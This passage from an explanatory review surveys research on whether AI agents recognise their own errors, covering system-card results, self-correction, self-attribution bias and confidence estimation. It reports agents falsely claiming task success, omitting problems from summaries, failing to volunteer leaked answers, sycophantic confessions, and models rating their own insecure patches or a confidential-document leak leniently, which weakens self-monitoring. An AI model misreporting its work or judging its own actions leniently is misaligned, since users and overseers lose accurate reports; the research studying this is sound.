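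The examples aren't typical sessions, either. Anthropic chose those for Mythos 5 partly for their severity, and in both cards it uses the examples to support a claim that the model can't yet replace its researchers.

Anthropic also tests for some of these failures directly. In one test, it gives the model the transcript of a coding session that went partly wrong and asks for a summary of the work. Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic warns that these tests are short and therefore less predictive of behaviour in long sessions, where these failures are most likely. The monitoring session ran to more than 2,700 turns. The summary test also differs from catching oneself during a run, because the transcript isn't the model's own work and the model is told when to look back.

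The Mythos 5 card repeats the warning, but Anthropic expects models' relative scores on the summary test to predict their behaviour in real use.

Newer models haven't eliminated the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that, in an automated audit, the new model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

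### 160 runs without an admitted failure

Unless someone complains, an agent's final report may be the only sign that something went wrong. Another developer, working alone, tested such reports by running a browser agent 160 times on four small tasks, including logging in to a website and deleting items from a page. Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b each attempted every task 20 times. After each run, a program checked the state of the page against a success condition that the agent had never seen.

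In 91 runs the agent claimed success without meeting the condition. Five more runs reached the step limit without a conclusion. No agent reported that it had failed, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate were both zero.

The result applies only to these tasks and models. Both models passed the login task every time, but on two other tasks they failed at least 18 runs out of 20. Such extreme rates might mean that the hidden condition did not match the agents' understanding of the task. In a separate test, the developer broke the login session halfway through, and Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents notice explicit errors more readily than silently wrong results.

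An older model, Llama-3.3-70B, failed the login task in 34 of 89 additional runs. In one, it correctly noted that a "Logout" link meant the login had worked, but instead of stopping, it clicked the link and logged itself out. In its final report, it cited the "Login" link that had reappeared as proof of success. Nobody can repeat the test in the same form because the company serving the model has withdrawn it.

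None of these runs shows what the agents would have said if someone had challenged their reports.

### What the complaint supplies

Suppose an agent has said it is watching a code change, and the user writes that the change is failing its tests and asks whether the agent is watching it. The agent learns from the message that something is wrong, where the problem is and which of its claims to doubt, so it only has to find the cause. To notice the fault unprompted, it would have had to decide, in the middle of other work, to check its claim to be watching. An agent can therefore be good at explaining its failures and still poor at recognising them. In one Mythos 5 session, the agent remarked that the user's doubts had exposed a real error for the third time.

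The complaint also encourages the agent to agree, because language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. When the O'Reilly developer asked the planning agent to examine its own behaviour, it wrote: "If you say yes, I produce action. If you say no, I diagnose." The agent was answering a leading question, so its statement is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. Models can also give explanations that leave out what influenced them, as they did in the experiments with planted hints.

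Compliance doesn't account for every explanation an agent gives. When the developer also suggested that the agent was paying too much attention to the most recent messages, it replied that it had found no evidence for this. In another session in the Mythos 5 card, a user doubted a reported security flaw. The agent looked up the test session and found no activity, which meant it had never run the test. The user hadn't supplied that fact, and anyone could verify it, which is much less true of a reply like "You're right, I fell back into the pattern".

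Anthropic tested whether models would report leaked answers they came across while working on problems with access to the company's internal systems. When asked in a follow-up message, the models admitted having seen leaked information in the vast majority of cases. Without an instruction to report leaks, only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 volunteered that they had seen any. Even with such an instruction, Mythos 5 failed to mention the leak in about a quarter of the episodes. The test concerns honesty as much as recognition, because a model may know that it has seen the answer and not say so.

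It also covers only episodes in which the model had seen a leak, so it doesn't measure how often models confess falsely. Suppose a user complains 100 times, 50 times about real errors and 50 times about sound work, and the agent admits fault in 48 of the first group and 40 of the second. The agent has admitted almost every real error, but only about 55% of its confessions are true. A fair test of explanations would need to include unfounded complaints.

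A fair test of recognition requires an agent to find the problem before anyone complains, and agents sometimes do. In one session, Mythos 5 wrote a tool for taking screenshots of a website, noted that using it could disrupt the user's video meeting, and used it anyway. Later, with no recorded complaint in between, it recalled that the user preferred a different tool, switched to it and finished the job.

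## Judging one's own errors and the same errors from someone else

An agent that overlooks a mistake until a user complains may be unable to recognise it, or may never have checked for it. One way to tell which is to show the model the same mistake presented as someone else's work.

People see bias more easily in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed eight biases. The students rated themselves at 5.31 on average and the average American at 6.75. In another experiment, 79 students who had rated themselves better than their average peer read a description of this tendency. Only 19 of them then accepted that their ratings were too favourable.

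### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) looked for a similar asymmetry in language models. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the model. An experimenter can therefore write an error and mark it as the user's or the model's.

In Tsui's example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the planted answer is 3. When the 3 is in the user's message, the model corrects it and explains the sum at some length. If the 3 instead appears in the model's own message, as if the model had just written it, and the model has to continue from there, it ends its turn without comment.

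A model that corrects the error for the user evidently has the knowledge to correct it. Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of this ability that disappears when the error is the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − *A*own / *A*user

Here *A*user is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in the user's message, and *A*own is the share when the error is in its own output. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recovered from 65.2% of planted errors in school maths problems when they came from the user, but from only 1.9% when they were in its own output. Its blind spot on these problems is 1 − 0.019 / 0.652, or 97%.

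The ratio doesn't show how good a model is at correcting errors overall. A model that recovers from 10% of the user's errors and 5% of its own has a blind spot of 50%, and so does one that recovers from 90% and 45%. The measure is negative if a model recovers from a larger share of its own errors than of the user's.

Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Their blind spot averaged 64.5% over three sets of problems. The first set has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 school maths problems with errors planted by GPT-4.1, and the third has 448 harder problems with real mistakes taken from other models' solutions. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

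| Problems | Error in the user's message (%) | Error in the model's own output (%) | Own output followed by "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui's test requires writing part of the model's own message, which most closed models don't allow, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest questions, where a lack of knowledge can't explain the result, since it corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own.

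### What the word "Wait" does

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the wrong output and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. The word doesn't locate the error or give the right answer, which suggests that the model was already able to fix the error but nothing had triggered it to do so. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. On the school maths problems, they raised accuracy to about 60%, compared with almost 80% for "Wait".

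Tsui traces the problem to training data. People who write example answers for a model seldom leave a mistake in and then correct it. In five common collections of training examples, the typical answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two collections generated by reasoning models it contained 30 and 170. A model trained on the first kind has had few examples of an assistant correcting itself. Tsui gave Llama-3.1-8B further training on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On school maths, it then recovered from 36.3% of its own errors, up from 1.9%. It also recovered from fewer of the user's errors (55.6%, down from 65.2%), which slightly exaggerates the improvement in the ratio between the two rates.

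Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to them.

It is also unclear whether the blind spot depends on whose error it is or on where the error appears in the conversation. A wrong answer in the user's message gives the model a new turn and prompts it to correct the error, whereas after a complete answer in its own message the model would normally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the model's role from the position in the conversation. Adding "Wait" changes the position too, because the model can no longer end its turn after the answer. A neutral word that also kept the turn open would be a useful comparison. "But" and "However" are not neutral, because both signal a change of mind.

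Tsui's study of the internal activity of two small models leaves the same question open. Tsui computed the average difference in activity between errors in the model's own turn and errors in the user's message, then subtracted it while the model was processing its own error. This moved the model towards the state it is in when reading a user's error. With a moderate adjustment, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 25.8% of its school maths errors instead of 1.9%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. So the distinction between the two roles does influence correction. But with a stronger adjustment, the model occasionally wrote the marker that opens its own turn before correcting the error, as if it were answering a message from the user. "Wait" barely moved the models in this direction and seems to work through a different mechanism.

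Like a user's complaint, "Wait" hints at a problem. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so the hint is always justified there, and the 89.3% figure doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. An agent that added "Wait" to every step might treat correct steps as suspect, just as the monitor that flags every run also flags the good ones.

### An attempt at a formal explanation

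In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim to explain both of Tsui's main results mathematically. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues to write. In their theory, this depends on ρ, the spectral radius of the matrix that carries the disturbance forward. Each time the matrix acts on the disturbance, it multiplies the disturbance's size by roughly ρ.

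Their first theorem states that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1, so that errors don't fade. The second states that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if and only if the relative size of its effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds a threshold:

κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

These theorems don't fit together. The threshold is zero when ρ is 1 and negative when ρ is larger, so any word should cure the blind spot in the models that have it. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" in this range. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", they assume a ρ of 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their value of 0.243 for the word. But according to the first theorem, a model with a ρ of 0.95 has no blind spot. For the two ordinary models they measured, they report ρ values of 1.22 and 1.31.

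In the proof of their second theorem, Petrova and Vejsiu derive that κ must be below the threshold but conclude that it must be above it. Their first proof treats the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state and the user's error as text in the prompt, although both were text inserted by the experimenter in Tsui's experiment. They report a close fit to measured blind spots, but their theory does not explain why "Wait" works.

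### Asking the model for a verdict

Tsui did not ask the models to check anything, so the blind spot could arise because they never start checking. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate a piece of code or an action. The newest of these models was GPT-5.

Two of their four datasets on code and tool use come from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. For the first, the model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated its correctness, and the benchmark's tests checked whether it worked. For the second, the researchers hid comments in the code, disguised as maintainers' notes, with instructions to do something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

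The other two datasets concern agents that use a computer. One has 200 prepared situations, including phishing emails, fake virus warnings and legitimate notifications. In the other, an agent that handles a company's email faces replacement and can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The researchers compared three placements of the patch or action being rated. In the fresh-context version, it appeared in a user's message with no earlier conversation. In the previous-turn version, it appeared in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model produced and rated it in a single response.

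For correctness, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones best in a fresh context. This was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the model's patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

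The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Adding one point to every rating would have left it unchanged, since the patches would have stayed in the same order. The bias was therefore strongest on the failing patches, where an accurate check would have been most useful. However, the 0.99 is remarkably high for a rater that only reads the code, and on harder code the AUROC might start lower and have less room to fall.

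The bias could have a larger effect on decisions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was its own earlier output. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Not every model showed the bias on every dataset.

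### Being told who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate work more leniently when they believe it is their own. They left the insecure patches in a user's message and changed only the statement about who had written them. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about its origin. For a given model, the average ratings usually stayed within about half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. Xiao and Yu similarly found that it made little difference whose notes their search agents were told they were continuing.

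Placing work in the model's own turn mattered much more than telling the model it had written the work, but in the coding tests placement mattered mainly when the model had really written the patch. The bias mostly disappeared when the researchers put another model's patch in the same position. Something about a model's own work apparently affects its judgement when that work appears in its own turn, and merely stating authorship doesn't have this effect. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own answers, but leave the mechanism to future research.

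A disposition to be consistent might be enough to explain why a model judges its own errors more leniently than the same errors from someone else. A model that has just presented a patch as the solution to a problem would contradict itself by rating it 2 out of 10, but in a fresh context it could give the same rating without contradiction.

This seems to conflict with Tsui, whose models overlooked errors that appeared in their own turn but that they had not produced. The results may differ because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating and Tsui did not. If so, much of Tsui's blind spot arises because nothing prompts the models to check, while self-attribution bias distorts a check that is already under way. This would also explain why reasoning models, which often start checking by themselves, did well in Tsui's tests, while giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently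 reduce its self-attribution bias. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different tasks and models.

An agent would then need help both with looking for its own errors and with judging them. A reminder can make it look, but it may still judge the ones it finds too leniently.

### Why a self-check can pass its test and fail in use

Developers often test a self-check on a fixed set of good and bad examples because they know the right verdict for each. In the coding test, a monitor that rated another model's patches scored 0.99 even when the patches appeared in the monitor's own turn. When it rated its own patches in the same position, it scored 0.89 or 0.92. A developer who saw only the 0.99 would have no reason to suspect that the placement was a problem.

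Suppose a monitor blocks every patch it rates below 6. The developer tests it on 100 bad patches from elsewhere. It rates 60 of them 3 or lower, 35 of them 4 or 5, and 5 of them 6 or higher, so it blocks 95. Now suppose the agent writes 100 equally bad patches and the monitor rates each of them two points higher. The 35 that would have been rated 4 or 5 now get a 6 or 7 and pass, so the monitor blocks only 60. These numbers are invented, but they show how a threshold that works on the test set can fail on the agent's own work.

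Planted errors may also be easier to see. An error that a model makes and leaves uncorrected is more likely than a planted one to involve something the model doesn't understand. Tsui collected such uncorrected errors from three small models and presented them as the user's. The models recovered from only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the kind of problem. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the planted school maths errors in a user's message but only 12.4% of its own maths errors, even after Tsui left out two sets of competition problems. The remaining problems may still have been harder than the school maths, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the errors' origin.

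Even after the change of placement, these small models left about nine in ten of their own errors uncorrected. The fresh-context ratings in the coding test suggest that larger models can recognise many more of their own failures, but rating a patch is easier than repairing it.

### Reviewing in a fresh context

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues recommend having the model judge its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on whole pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways, with three runs of each.

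| Review | Planted errors found (%) | Reported problems that matched a planted error (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Same session | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Second review in the same session | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is high only when both are high. Review in a new session scored clearly higher than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), although the language of the reviews also differed between the two. Its advantage over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

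An earlier version of Song's paper claimed that lead as a finding. Song withdrew the claim after discovering that most of the text in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the difference would still be significant. Song can't verify the remaining records of these reviews either, so they are weak evidence for any conclusion.

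The test may also underestimate the benefit of a new session, because it used planted errors. If self-attribution bias mainly makes a model more lenient about mistakes it really made, it would have little effect on a same-session review of planted ones. The low scores may also understate how well reviewers found errors, because a reviewer would have got no credit for reporting a genuine flaw that Song hadn't planted.

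Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the same 30 pieces. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a new session. But the two models found partly different errors, and one review by each together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by Claude. This combination did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

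A fresh reviewer lacks the history of the run. This matters little when the error is a wrong date in a tutorial, but a reviewer who sees only the tenth search for the bridge's designer can't tell that nine others came before it. Likewise, a reviewer who reads only the chemistry agent's conclusion doesn't learn that the agent's control was flawed.

The harness can also give the reviewer the history by copying the whole transcript into a user's message in a new conversation. This keeps the evidence and changes only where it appears. It takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the transcript again instead of reusing the computation from the original conversation. The transcript also includes the agent's reasons for each step, which might persuade the reviewer as they persuaded the agent. Khullar and colleagues did not test runs with many turns, or runs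 in which a summary has replaced part of the transcript, so their results don't establish how much of the advantage would remain in a long search.

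## Predicting success before, during and after a task

An agent can estimate how likely its work is to succeed without identifying a particular error, which a reviewer with a fresh context still has to do. Before its first search for the bridge's designer, it might put its chances at 60%, then revise the estimate after each search. This becomes prospective hedging if something depends on the estimate, such as a rule that the agent hands the question to a person when the estimate falls below 30%.

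### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated chances of success match how often it succeeds. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is the tendency to give higher chances to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is again the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

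Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and each succeeds at four. The first estimates a 40% chance of success on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its estimates don't help identify the six failures. The second gives 90% for the four successes and 80% for the six failures. Its AUROC is 1, but its average estimate is 84%, so it is overconfident by 44 points. Someone with a record of the second agent's results could learn to treat 80% as a sign of failure, but no such correction would make the first agent's estimates useful for choosing between tasks.

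### Estimates at different stages of a coding run

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of success before, during and after coding runs. They chose 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines of code across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

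The estimates came from a second agent built on the same model as the one doing the task. It could read files and version history but couldn't run or change code. Before the run, it had the task description and the code repository. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps, it also had the record of the run so far. After the run, it had the description, the repository and the finished patch. Another version of the agent received the same material after the run, but had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

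The estimator was a separate agent, so it wasn't judging work in its own turn, which Khullar and colleagues found models judge leniently. Its estimates were still far too high at most stages.

| Average stated chance of success (%) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| At 25% of the steps | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| At 50% | 63 | 80 | 37 |
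| At 75% | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the run | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After the run, looking for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| *Actual success rate* | *35* | *22* | *27* |

Discrimination was poor throughout.

| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| At 25% of the steps | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| At 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| At 75% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
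| After the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After the run, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing more of the run may have helped Gemini, but it made no difference to GPT and may have hurt Claude. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, chance could easily produce differences of this size. The 95% interval for Claude's 0.64 before the run is 0.49 to 0.78, so even that figure is compatible with guessing.

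The estimated chance of success usually fell during the run, in 97% of cases for Claude and 71% for GPT. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The drop brought the average estimate closer to the actual success rate for GPT and Gemini, but estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points against 38), so stopping its runs after a sharp drop would have worked a little worse than stopping them at random. Estimates may have fallen in both kinds of run because an unfinished patch looks incomplete whether or not it will eventually work, or because the estimator was prompted to consider signs of confusion, but the study didn't test either explanation.

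All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the run than after it, even though the later estimator had the same information plus the patch. None of the differences is statistically significant. Three independent coin tosses would all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the agreement between the models is only weak evidence of a real difference.

One case shows how a patch might mislead an estimator. The task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the estimator gave the agent a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the agent had to know the exact internal name of a setting without being able to look it up. After the run, the estimator raised its estimate to 82% because the patch's logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

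The instruction to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate, but not always because the model had become better at finding failures. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones, so they were no better at separating the two than before. Kaddour and colleagues point out that Platt scaling, a statistical correction that fits estimates to known outcomes, calibrates GPT's ordinary estimates much better than the instruction does. But when estimates barely separate successes from failures, such a correction presumably gives nearly every task the same chance of success, about 35%, like the agent that always says 40%. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones, which would be a real improvement, but the difference could be random.

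Asking three models for a forecast didn't solve the problem either. Before the run, they predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct.

### Estimates from the agent doing the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had agents estimate their own chance of success while working on a task. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing reported issues in real software. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls and had to give an estimate after every call. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

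All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, which performed worst on the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Models with a reasoning stage did no better than models without one.

During a run, the Sonnet models first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, then became worse at it than they were at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but eventually closed much of the gap. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, made this distinction significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call.

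Claude's confidence rose during the run in one study and fell in the other. The acting agent made the estimates in the first study and a separate agent made them in the second, which would fit the finding that models judge their own actions more leniently. But the studies also used different Claude models, tasks and prompts. A direct test would be to ask the acting agent and a separate copy for estimates at the same points in the same runs.

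*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests that confidence may rise because of what it calls hypothesis lock-in. In this simplified account, a language model makes an initial guess, writes reasoning that depends on the guess, and then states its confidence after reading the whole text. The reasoning is more likely to agree with the guess than to contradict it, even when the guess is wrong.

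Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance that its diagnosis of a bug is correct. It then writes five paragraphs supporting the diagnosis and treats each as weak evidence, 1.5 times as likely to appear if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so its confidence rises to 88%. If the model would have written the same paragraphs for a wrong diagnosis, they are not evidence and its confidence should still be 50%. In an agent run, tool results can contradict the diagnosis, so confidence should rise less than in pure reasoning, at least if the agent pays attention to those results.

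### When a rational choice loses money

An inflated estimate does damage when a decision depends on it. In another of their experiments, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if the program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Declining cost nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, accepting has an expected value of

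*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

which is positive when *p* is above 50%. This is the same as the rule for the bridge search, *pV* > *c*, with a prize of 2 and an entry price of 1.

A model that puts its chances at 80% expects to gain $0.60 per contract. If its true chance is 40%, it will lose $0.20 on average and should have declined. Accepting was rational given its estimate, so the model needs a better estimate rather than advice about how to make decisions.

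Overconfidence is harmless if the true chance of success is also above the threshold. A model that predicts a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 70% is right to accept the contract, and gains $0.40 on average. But if failure costs $4 instead of $1, the threshold rises to 80%. The model would still accept, and would lose an average of $0.50 per contract.

The models' decisions were close to rational, in that each model almost always accepted contracts when its estimate was above a certain level and declined them when it was below. Gemma2 27B, by contrast, often worked out the right button but pressed another. Acting consistently was easier in the contract experiment because the model had to state its estimate and decision in a single line.

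The models' thresholds were generally above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. On that interpretation, a threshold of 70% means that a loss counts about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as much as an equal gain. The models may instead discount their own estimates and require a higher one to compensate. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from whatever guides the decision.

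### Learning from failed contracts

All earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, including the model's programs and the results. Barkan and colleagues built the series from tasks that every model had solved and tasks that every model had failed, so that on average the models could solve half the contracts. After eight contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success on the ninth was still above 50%.

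Some models nevertheless made better decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

Accepting fewer contracts doesn't raise profits by itself. If *a*S is the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and *a*F the share of unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract offered is

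½(*a*S − *a*F)

A model that accepts every contract, declines every contract or chooses at random earns nothing on average. Sonnet 3.5's profits rose even though its estimates got no better at separating good contracts from bad ones. It must therefore have been able to tell some of them apart at the start, when it was accepting too many of both. The failures seem to have changed how it used its estimates.

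The models were also told that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more careful afterwards, so the failures weren't the only influence on them. Testing the models without this advice would show how much they learned from the results alone. The tasks may also have been unusually easy to tell apart, since the models could all solve the same ones in practice. In a separate test on all 1,140 tasks in the collection, every model was again overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

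### A trained monitor of partial runs

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, provide evidence that an unfinished run contains signs of how it will end, so the agents' poor estimates may not be due to a lack of such signs. They trained a small monitor on tens of thousands of recorded agent runs from four benchmarks, giving it only the traces and whether each run had succeeded.

The monitor records each step's action, tool and result, then converts the words in the record into a list of weighted frequencies. It assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 event types learned from the data. A small neural network with a memory of earlier events then updates the estimated risk of failure. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the monitor would flag about 10% of successful runs.

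The table gives results for the version that predicts whether a run will eventually fail. Its last column counts missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Failed runs flagged (%) | Successful runs flagged (%) | Average share of a failed run still to come at the alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 66 | 9 | 40 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 88 | 11 | 55 |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 70 | 10 | 56 |
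| TerminalBench (command line) | 88 | 11 | 62 |

These hit rates are high for such low false alarm rates, and many of the alarms came early enough to save much of the run. In one example, an agent was helping a customer whose phone couldn't send picture messages. The agent called a tool that wasn't available, repeated several repairs and never changed the phone's network mode. A version of the monitor that predicts failure within three steps raised an alarm at step 13 of 20. The alarm would give the agent a reason to look for a failure pattern but, like a low confidence score, it doesn't identify which one.

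Every task the monitor was tested on also appeared in its training data, an advantage that an agent doesn't have on a new task. TerminalBench has about 34,400 runs of only 89 tasks, nearly 390 runs per task, so the monitor could learn which tasks usually end in failure. A simpler version, which averaged the word frequencies over the run so far and ignored the order of the steps, predicted eventual failure about as well. This would be expected if the monitor mainly recognises hard tasks or weak agents, although other explanations are possible. Huang and colleagues say they haven't tested it on new tasks or new agents.

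The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model not trained for this task, to read 200 partial runs from each benchmark and estimate the chance of failure within the next three steps. On SkillsBench, it scored 0.08 on a ranking measure where guessing would score about 0.09, while the trained monitor scored 0.59. On WebArena and τ²-Bench, the language model did better than guessing but much worse than the monitor. The comparison favours the monitor, because predicting failure within three steps requires knowing when a run is about to end, and only the monitor had thousands of examples from which it could learn the usual length of runs.

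### Signals in the text and inside the model

Other predictors work on a model's reasoning about a single question. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, counted confident phrases, such as "I think it's correct", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure", in the reasoning of four models on competition maths. When uncertain phrases outnumbered confident ones, the final answer was always wrong. When confident phrases dominated, it was right 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

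An outside program can therefore often detect failure from words the model has already written. The model didn't necessarily act on those words, and some runs looped until they reached the length limit. Zhang and colleagues used such signals to stop hopeless attempts and ask for a short outline instead, which cut the amount of text by 63% to 94% and largely preserved accuracy. Cao and colleagues' harness similarly acted on confidence ratings that hadn't consistently changed how long the model reasoned.

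Zhang and colleagues also examined hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A simple classifier predicted with about 97% to 99% accuracy whether the model would solve a problem, using only the hidden state at the end of the question, before any reasoning. But the problems came from several competitions that differed in difficulty, so the classifier may have learned to recognise hard questions, and they acknowledge that difficulty may explain part of the result.

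Other studies try to rule out this explanation. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced successes and failures by difficulty and still found a signal within the first few words of reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 from the hidden state at the first reasoning step, almost as high as the 0.80 from the whole trace. Its title calls this signal "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it indicates an error but doesn't control whether the model makes one.

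The signal can sometimes be read from the text, however. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether answers would be correct from their first 48 tokens, using answers that had not yet stated a result. Hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.76 on the first set of questions, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that read the words. In further tests across different questions, hidden states didn't beat every text-based method, although some signal remained when the paper compared two answers to the same question. That comparison is the most informative because it holds the difficulty of the question constant.

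### The commitment point

In some failures, the early part of an answer predicts the error better than the whole answer does. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each token they wrote. They then tried to predict wrong answers from the first 128 tokens, 256 tokens, and so on up to 2,048, and compared each prediction with one based on the complete reasoning.

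If the prediction was best at an early point and then became worse, they called the pattern "committed failure" and the best point the "commitment point". In their interpretation, the model has settled on a wrong approach by then, and the uncertainty of later tokens mostly reflects how it carries out that approach. If the prediction was best with the full text, they called the pattern "persistent uncertainty". The framework's predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and question set.

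The commitment point is less precise than its name suggests. It is the best of six possible lengths, and the best of six noisy results will sometimes beat the full text by luck. It also describes a whole set of answers from one model, so an agent can't use it to detect that it has just committed to a particular mistake.

Even so, committed failure would be a problem for the common safeguard of asking the same model several times and trusting the majority answer. If a model starts with the same wrong approach in nine out of ten attempts, the majority answer will nearly always be wrong, and the agreement will look like strong confirmation. Repetition is much more useful when the model is uncertain, because its answers then tend to differ.

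### Confidence that a model can use

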